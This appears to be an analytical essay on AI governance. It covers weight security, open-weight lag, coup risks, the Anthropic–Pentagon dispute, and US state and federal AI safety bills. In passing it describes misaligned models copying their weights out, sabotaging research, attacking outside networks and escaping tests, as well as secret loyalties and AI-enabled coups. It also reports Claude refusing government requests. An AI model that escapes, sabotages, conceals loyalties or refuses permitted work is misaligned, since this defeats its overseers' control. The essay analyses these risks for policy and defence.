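If a misaligned system copied itself to outside computers, its developer could no longer shut it down. Hardware that stops a thief from removing the weights also stops the model from sending them out. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat. They say that the defences needed against it overlap substantially with defences against states, though their first draft includes none designed specifically for it. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force hopes that containing such systems will give researchers more time to work on alignment.

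Containment has to withstand the model's own abilities. Models have already taken over AISI's simulated company network, so a developer would be unwise to rely on software defences alone. A physical limit on outgoing data is harder for a model to get around through hacking or persuasion.

A misaligned system can also do harm while its weights stay where they are. It could sabotage the research it is helping with, or influence how the company trains its successor. It could also attack other organisations over the internet, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July 2026. A limit on copying weights would not have prevented that attack, but running the agents on a network with no outside connection would have.

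### People who already control the model

Weight security would not stop the chief executive in the earlier example, who has engineers build him a private model, because it only keeps out people who lack permission. SL3's protections against insiders mainly address theft, and he can use the model without stealing the weights.

Restraining a company's own chief executive requires different controls from preventing theft. Anthropic's policy recommends monitoring and internal restrictions strong enough that nobody, including the chief executive, can get around a company's rules on using its models. This is another industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. *AI Integrity* (2026) concentrates on tampering, including secret loyalties, where someone covertly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. It proposes protections at levels that correspond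 to SL4 and SL5.

Some of the usual security measures would help a little. For example, if two people must approve any sensitive operation, a conspirator needs an accomplice. But a chief executive who appoints both people can probably get their approval.

Very strong security may strengthen whoever is in charge, because fewer employees would see what the best model was doing and outsiders would find it harder to check. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and Nevo wants the government to own the most secure data centres. A government that owned the data centres and vetted the staff could take control of the model with few further steps.

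Theft can concentrate power too. The newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration* warns that a state could use a stolen model for surveillance and military power, and make totalitarian rule permanent. People who fear dictatorship therefore have good reason to want protection from foreign theft, but also to demand checks on insiders before they accept SL5.

### When open models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. Securing a model also does little to prevent misuse once a different model with similar abilities is public, because a criminal can download that one instead.

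The protection lasts somewhat longer than the lag because a thief can steal the weights before release. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a comparable open model appears four months after the release. A thief who copies the model on the first day has seven months with an ability that the public lacks, while one who copies it two months after release has only two. The lag is also an average, and a particular dangerous ability could take much longer to appear in open models if open-weight developers withhold models that have it.

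The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Seven months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably too short to prepare hospitals for a new kind of biological attack. The delay would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal eight months of progress at today's rate. Effective security also keeps thieves behind with each new model, whereas a state that could steal every model would always be level with the leader.

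The lag is a problem for the plan to activate SL5 only when necessary. If a company discovers that a model is dangerous on the day of its release and needs six months to activate SL5, a comparable open model may arrive two months before SL5 is active. If the company makes the discovery three months earlier, it gets one month of full protection before the open model arrives. A company would therefore have to start activating SL5 when it expected a dangerous model, before it had one.

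Open-weight advocates can reasonably ask why anyone should spend billions on such a short delay. They also argue that open models let independent researchers study the weights directly, let defenders adapt the models to their own needs, and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Britain's uncertain access to American models in 2026 makes the last point more persuasive, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever a foreign company or president decides.

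The main reply is that release is irreversible. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The short lag also shows only that protection against misuse is temporary, and a temporary delay can be valuable if defenders use it. And the existence of an equally capable open model would be little comfort if a misaligned system had escaped, because the developer would still need to find and stop it. These replies leave the advocates' argument about power largely intact, since preventing theft places no limit on the companies that own the models. (Whether governments should restrict the release of weights is a separate question, which involves sharper conflicts between risks.)

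The US testing framework of August 2026 leaves out open-weight models. Park argues in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that this puts closed developers at a disadvantage. The framework is voluntary, which limits the disadvantage, but closed developers that pay for strong security still have to compete with developers whose weights need no protection from theft.

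### Standards, contracts and mandates

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that invests heavily by itself falls behind competitors that don't. Anthropic's refusal to commit to SL4 unilaterally is fairly direct evidence for the second reason.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compares four approaches for AI. Its ratings of the four approaches are judgements, not measured results.

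| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | High | High | High |
| Condition of federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

A contract condition applies only to companies that want federal business, and Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict terms could drive some of them away. Certification gives companies a weaker incentive, mainly the embarrassment of not being certified, but they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

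*AI Integrity* favours voluntary standards from NIST, which would give developers clear guidance without a rigid mandate. A voluntary approach makes sense for SL5, because a law can't usefully require what nobody yet knows how to do. It makes less sense for SL2, where RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures and many ordinary organisations already use them. An SL2 mandate would cost a frontier developer little and would stop the most careless developers from storing weights on laptops.

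*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, then letting the government set stricter requirements as models become more capable. This way, officials would know how secure each company is before deciding what to require of it. At SL4 and SL5, companies might also need help from their country's intelligence agencies, so a law requiring those levels should say what the agencies may do inside the companies.

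## Policies that help against one risk and worsen another

Strong security for model weights protects them from theft, but it can also hide what a company's leaders or a government are doing with the model. Other policies have much larger side effects, making one AI catastrophe less likely but another more likely. Whether they help overall depends on which danger is greater.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy halves the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI but doubles the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Ana puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 2%, so by her estimates the policy removes five percentage points of risk and adds two. Ben puts the chances at 4% and 6%, so by his estimates it removes two points and adds six. They disagree about whether the policy makes the world safer even though they agree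 about how it changes each risk. The policy looks good only to people who think a misalignment catastrophe is more than twice as likely as a seizure of power.

Making such a policy cheaper won't persuade Ben, because he objects to its effects. Central control had this problem in the invented payoff table, where it was worth 40 under misalignment and −40 under power concentration.

### How AI could make it easier to seize power

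People who want to stage a coup normally need a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey orders and officials have to carry them out, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that very advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on, such as military robots.
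- A few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development.

"AI-Enabled Coups" says the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Moving control of AI from a company to a government therefore makes a coup harder for the company's leaders but easier for heads of state and military officials.

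Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at the relevant skills, so any probability is a guess. But people who mainly fear misalignment also have reason to take the risk seriously. Plotters would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power and couldn't easily ask other people to check those systems, which a misaligned system might exploit.

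### Restricting open-weight models

A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would make it harder for criminals and terrorists to get a model without safeguards. It would also leave the best models with a few companies and the governments able to influence them.

Whether the ban does more good than harm depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that stopping dangerous technology from spreading matters more when attackers have the advantage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) If a model finds flaws in software, defenders can use a copy to find and fix the same flaws. But if a model helps someone design a pathogen, a hospital with its own copy may still have no vaccine. A ban could therefore make much more sense for a model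 that is dangerous in biology than for one that is good only at hacking.

The case for open release also depends on how much protection open models give against a powerful group. At today's pace, people with a model four months behind the best one might defend themselves reasonably well. But the situation Davidson and colleagues fear most is one where AI speeds up research enough to fit years of progress into those four months. The older model may then be nearly useless against the newest one.

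The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin wants to avoid transformative AI becoming closed and centralised, and proposes developing technologies that favour defenders. If these worked, there would be less need to restrict open models. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. This could mean giving access to rival companies, courts and legislators without letting everyone download the weights.

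### Merging development into one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that the US government will have to ban private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project. Winter and Bullock say he expects this to happen, perhaps as early as 2027 or 2028.

A merger would remove the pressure on Western developers to cut corners in order to beat one another. Pooling their computers might also lengthen the American lead over China, giving the project time to slow down when its systems became dangerous. The government could also protect one project with its best security.

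Forethought, the research organisation that also published Davidson and colleagues' paper, questions how large these benefits would be. Regulation could reduce racing between separate companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine one another's products. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work or trying harder to steal the model. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

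The main drawback is that nobody outside the project would have comparable systems or the expertise to expose abuses. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the president than any of several competing companies would. The government could reduce these effects by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by banning the project from political lobbying. But such rules would be easier to abandon than competition, since a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

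Forethought concludes that the overall effect is "very unclear", but tentatively guesses that a merger would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. Some critics object that extra projects add danger even if none of them hurries. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. This calculation overstates the difference, because companies that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, but it is still a serious argument for fewer projects.

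Other critics expect a merged project to be much slower. That would appeal to people who want more time to solve alignment, but those who want to stay ahead of China would see it as a reason not to merge. Supporting a merger requires believing that it would greatly reduce the risk of misalignment and that checks on the project would still work once it became powerful. The second belief seems harder to defend, because Forethought has seen no plan for such checks that is nearly robust enough.

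### Emergency powers over developers

If a misaligned system were spreading, a president with emergency powers could order companies to shut down their models within hours, while Congress might take months to pass a law. Winter and Bullock say that writers on AI governance long focused on such powers because the classic catastrophes seemed to require quick executive action.

Emergency powers are dangerous because the president usually decides what counts as an emergency. They do more good than harm only if presidents are more likely to use them against real threats than against critics and rivals. People who trust the current government to do this may not trust the next one, which will inherit the same powers.

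The Defense Production Act, which gives the US government authority over private industry for national defence, can help against one risk and worsen another. The Biden administration relied on it for a proposed rule that would have required AI companies to report periodically to the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions.

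### The Department of War and Anthropic

The threat came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

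On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws.

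The department argues that an army can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product will support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaves during a war, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but shouldn't control lawful military uses of a critical system.

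Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company said it accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it couldn't see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

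Each side presented itself as preventing a dangerous concentration of power. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of seeking a veto over the armed forces, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". People worried about concentrated power might therefore side with either the department or Anthropic, depending on whether they fear company bosses or presidents more.

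The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found the broader measures "illegal and baseless". The government's conduct weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

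On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

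The department's worry about reliability is legitimate, because Anthropic can train new refusals into its next model even if it can't change one it has delivered. This is a good reason to test each version, as the department already does, or to buy from another company. It doesn't explain why a military contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated commercial work. The objection to Anthropic's limits is also harder to understand because OpenAI says its own contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

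In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the full court reverses the September ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, even though Lin struck down the broader restrictions.

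### Monitoring large computing purchases

Governments could require chipmakers and cloud companies to report anyone who buys enough computing power to train a frontier model. The state disclosure laws apply to developers above a computing threshold, but a developer that wants to stay hidden is unlikely to report crossing it. Records from sellers could reveal a reckless developer, a criminal group, or a company secretly building a system for its own leaders. Enforcing a limit on training would probably require these records too.

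A government could use the same records to see which organisations could compete with its preferred developer and who supplies them. Hegseth's directive would have forbidden any cloud company with military business from selling computing power to Anthropic. A register of purchases would have made that ban easier to enforce.

Monitoring is fairly safe if officials can only look at the records, but much more dangerous if they can also cut off a buyer without a court's approval. People who fear secret projects more than their own government will tend to support it. Civil libertarians and small developers have more reason to object, especially if officials keep lowering the threshold.

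Regulators may well want to lower the threshold for registering purchases of computing power. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system, which was among the best of its time. If dangerous models become that cheap to train, a register of only the largest purchases will miss them. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also place many ordinary businesses and universities under surveillance.

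### Could the usual measures do harm too?

Disclosure can inform attackers and rivals, a risk that redactions can reduce, but it can also expose a company to action by its own government. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A law requiring companies to publish their safeguards would make it easier for the Pentagon to find ones it dislikes, so companies might adopt fewer.

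Incident reports can give officials leverage over companies. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in Lin's record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly to defend the designation. Nobody had reported it under an incident-reporting law, but a company that remembers it might hesitate to tell the government about its next fault.

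Government expertise can do harm if misused. Specialists who can find a hidden loyalty in a model probably know a good deal about how to put one there. They could also help a president decide which company to take over and keep its systems running afterwards. The US testing centre makes informal reports to the White House, so its findings could also serve political purposes.

These dangers seem smaller than those of a merged project or emergency powers. A disclosure law doesn't let anyone seize a model, and a would-be autocrat would need much more than a testing team. But the measures would make power concentration worse if they added more risk of abuse than they removed. Supporters have to show that this won't happen before calling them no-regret, and low compliance costs are no evidence either way.

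### Winter and Bullock's replies

Winter and Bullock take the objection seriously and say that the risk of concentrated power should place "serious constraints" on the authority people give to governments, so they left expanded emergency powers out of their programme. They cite the Anthropic dispute as an example, because the government appeared to be abusing powers that it might need in a real emergency.

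Winter and Bullock's programme sensibly leaves out new powers, but the government already had the powers it used against Anthropic. Better information and more specialists would make those powers more effective. A president who knew which company had the most useful model, and had people able to run it, could make a more credible threat. The programme's effects therefore depend on the powers already in law.

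They also reply that many measures help a government protect its citizens without equally increasing its ability to threaten them. This is convincing for some measures, such as a team that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, which gives a president little to use against opponents. It is less convincing for detailed, confidential reports about companies' systems, which officials could use selectively.

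Their main safeguard against overzealous agencies is oversight by Congress and the White House. White House oversight can restrain a rogue agency, but it doesn't protect against a president who abuses power. A reader of Bullock's article raised this problem, citing a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the reader said had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence. The US testing centre is already part of a department whose head answers to the president, so its staff may lose their jobs if they refuse an improper request.

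Congress can do more, but only if its members learn of an abuse and are willing to confront the president. The law that Lin considered required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and explain why he was acting. He wrote to them, but his letters did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. The notice requirement did not give the committees any power to stop him.

Winter and Bullock's most original proposal is law-following AI. The government would develop tests of whether a model refuses illegal orders, and Congress would forbid officials to use models that fail. This could restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and civil servants provide. For example, a law-following system would refuse a president's order to falsify election results.

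The proposal is promising, but it has three weaknesses. Some dangerous orders are legal, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. The legality of others is unclear, as the split between the courts shows. And officials willing to break the law could use an unapproved model or remove the safeguards from an approved one, particularly if the agency that runs the tests answers to them. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the department could also describe a model trained to refuse certain orders as unreliable, so Congress would need to say explicitly that refusing an illegal order doesn't make a supplier a security risk.

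Together, these replies work fairly well against an agency that oversteps its authority under a president and Congress who respect the law, but much less well against a president who controls the agency and has a compliant Congress. People who fear power concentration worry most about the second case.

### Designs that reduce the danger

Good design can sometimes turn a divisive policy into one that both camps support. If safeguards meant that the policy in the first example raised the chance of a seizure of power by a tenth instead of doubling it, Ben would estimate that it removed two percentage points of risk and added 0.6, so he and Ana would both have reason to support it.

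The Anthropic case shows how much the wording of a power matters. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law Lin considered covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic's defence succeeded under the narrower definition but failed under the broader one.

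This is in some tension with Winter and Bullock's preference for flexible definitions. Because technology changes quickly, Congress could let an agency update the list of companies that must file reports, but fix in law what officials may do with the reports. For example, the law could allow officials to warn other developers or ask a court to halt a release, and forbid them to use the information to choose contractors or punish public criticism.

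Sending reports to several recipients makes it harder for one official to bury or exploit them. A company might send the same report to a federal agency, a state regulator and a congressional committee that includes the opposition. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so this works better for a summary of a model's misbehaviour than for instructions for reproducing it. Buying critical systems from multiple independent providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, also spreads control, so a secret loyalty in one company's model would not give someone control of every system the government uses.

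Publication should cover the government's conduct as well as the companies'. A law could require officials to publish every order they give a developer, and the reasons for it, within a month, with technical secrets removed. In the Anthropic case, much of the damaging evidence was the government's own posts, emails and memos, some of which the company obtained only after it sued.

Courts are more useful if they step in before a penalty becomes permanent. Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, about a month after the president's order, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Judges will often defer like this in wartime. Congress could let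 officials act immediately against an urgent danger but require them to justify the order to a judge within, say, two weeks.

Expiry dates deal with emergencies that never officially end. The designation of Anthropic had no end date. If such an order lapsed after 90 days unless Congress renewed it, the president would need Congress's consent to keep it in force. Legislators may renew emergency powers out of habit, so each renewal should require new evidence and a recorded vote.

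All these safeguards work only if somebody outside the executive is willing to use them and the president will obey a court. Where either is doubtful, the sensible course is to limit what the government can collect or control. A small testing team and public disclosure are much easier to defend than a merged national project, because they would give a bad government far less to misuse.

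## Whether shared measures win broader political support

Supporters of disclosure, audits and incident reporting often say these measures appeal to people who agree on little else. Events since 2024 partly support this claim. Former opponents have written joint proposals, and three US states have passed laws. But agreement on the measures hasn't settled whether states may require more than Congress does, and by December 2026 that question had divided the sponsors of the main federal bill.

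### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Constitutional lawyers use the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same decision for different reasons, without resolving their deeper disagreements. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed using such agreements in AI policy, between researchers concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and those concerned with much more capable systems that might come later. Members of both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect the next election and the second because a confused public would handle a later AI crisis badly.

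Stix and Maas think this approach suits cases where nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon and a practical problem can't wait. People who don't see AI as an emergency can deny that the problem is urgent, and Stix and Maas admit they are assuming that it is.

They also argue that a united field has more influence, because policymakers may treat a divided one as a set of interest groups. For example, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in the early 2000s and may have missed a chance to shape policy. But their few chosen examples can't show that unity usually works, and the treaty also depended on two governments wanting it.

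Agreeing on a policy without discussing the reasons for it has drawbacks. People who do this don't know which future questions they will disagree on. They may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that doesn't require anyone to do anything. They may also agree on a policy so early that they never have the discussion that would have led them to prefer a different one.

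### Opponents who wrote joint proposals

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month they jointly published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They wanted leading developers to disclose the abilities of models still in development, publish what they are training models to do, explain why they think their models are safe, and protect whistleblowers.

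This was specific enough to avoid the vagueness that worries Stix and Maas. California has since adopted versions of the last two measures, but doesn't require companies to tell the public about models before release.

Kokotajlo found common ground with a different set of opponents in 2025. He and his co-writers on the scenario *AI 2027* expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies. Members of both groups co-wrote an article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

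Kapoor (2025) and the other writers agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems by themselves. They support transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track the technology. They also want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored. They didn't have to compromise on their forecasts to agree on any of this. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

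These joint articles show that a person's forecast doesn't determine which policies they will accept. They are weaker evidence about politics, since a writer gives up very little by signing a joint article, and Kokotajlo took part in both. People can also use the word "transparency" for very different plans. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, published in 2026, discusses who should get real-time access to data centres, as part of a proposal centred on a verifiable deal between the United States and China. Someone who supports transparency as a modest first step may not want to go nearly that far.

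### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the legislature passed both by wide margins. The main political difference was that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Wiener left all of this out of SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, but he kept the reporting requirement for serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers.

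Some companies were also more supportive of the second bill, SB 53. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not endorse it. It endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote. OpenAI opposed both bills, although in August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern more widely. The most demanding state bills made little progress, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. SB 53 probably succeeded in large part because it was milder.

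But other things changed in that year. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, the California Working Group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favoured starting with disclosure, so Newsom could sign SB 53 as the result of a process he had started. More companies had also published safety frameworks by then, which made a law requiring them less of a change. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered and rejected a ban on state AI laws, which may have encouraged states to act while they could. With only two bills to compare, nobody can say how much each of these changes mattered.

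### Illinois and Utah

In 2026, a state bill stricter than SB 53 passed and another about as mild as SB 53 failed, which suggests that mildness is not the main factor in whether states pass such bills.

| Bill | Compared with SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Stricter | Passed, then vetoed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Stricter, with yearly audits and higher penalties for repeat violations | Became law |
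| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Similar, with added plans to protect children | Died in the state senate |

Illinois restored the outside audits that California had dropped. Earlier laws in California and New York may have made this easier. Those laws already required companies to write safety frameworks, so auditing whether companies followed them was a smaller step than it would have been in 2024. The attack on Hugging Face did not prompt the change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that legislators had passed the bill by early June, more than a month before the attack. Illinois still left out SB 1047's most contested parts, including its limits on releasing dangerous models.

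The Utah bill seemed more likely to pass. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google employee, and Republicans control the legislature. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and Fiefia withdrew it.

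The word "unfixable" suggests that a milder draft would not have helped. If the White House objected to any state regulation of AI developers, lighter duties would not have addressed its objection. A measure with support from several camps can still fail if one powerful opponent rejects it for a reason unrelated to how burdensome it is.

This doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many things besides AI can affect a local race. According to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he now plans to bring the bill back and says legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory, so the second version may be stricter than the first.

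### The federal bill

Two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, and authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. This preemption of state law drew most of the opposition.

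The draft's supporters had different reasons for backing it. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the Republican Erin Houchin said she didn't want fifty different state laws to make the country fall behind China, while Trahan spoke of growing threats to national security, safety and jobs. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two software industry groups supported the draft. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption clause. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against it. The Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock work, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written.

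On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a revised version of the safety provisions. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting, but would still let states regulate how people use AI and protect children. This restriction is narrower than the June clause but still broad enough to reach the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

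The reaction was much warmer. *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendly to the technology industry, praised it as "light-touch". Bullock and Hammond praised the same text for different reasons, which is an example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Public Knowledge, a critic in June, later backed the bill, and Trahan's office credited the group's criticisms with improving the bill.

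A sponsor's press release is expected to collect praise, but several supporters in this one still wanted changes. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the remaining preemption of state laws and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

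The bill's timing, as well as its better drafting, helps explain the warmer reaction. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before the bill appeared, and the press release from Trahan's office announcing the bill cited a model that had escaped its developer's tests. Some people who in May would have held out for a better bill may have been more willing to compromise by late July.

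The FRONTIER Act also contains an emergency power, a kind of measure that usually divides people who fear misalignment from people who fear the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Someone who fears the executive might therefore prefer the bill,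 with its time limits and hearings, to the current situation.

### Who may go further

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill that replaced the preemption clause with floor preemption. The federal law would set a minimum standard, and any more protective state law would survive, so Illinois could keep a stricter audit. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Trahan might advance the bill without him.

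Obernolte and Trahan had agreed on disclosure, audits and reporting since June. They could do so without saying whether these duties were a first step or the right amount, but a preemption clause requires them to choose. People who see the federal duties as a first step want states to be free to add more, while those who think the duties are about right see every addition as a needless burden. Stix and Maas warned that this kind of agreement can break down at unexpected points, although many people foresaw this particular problem.

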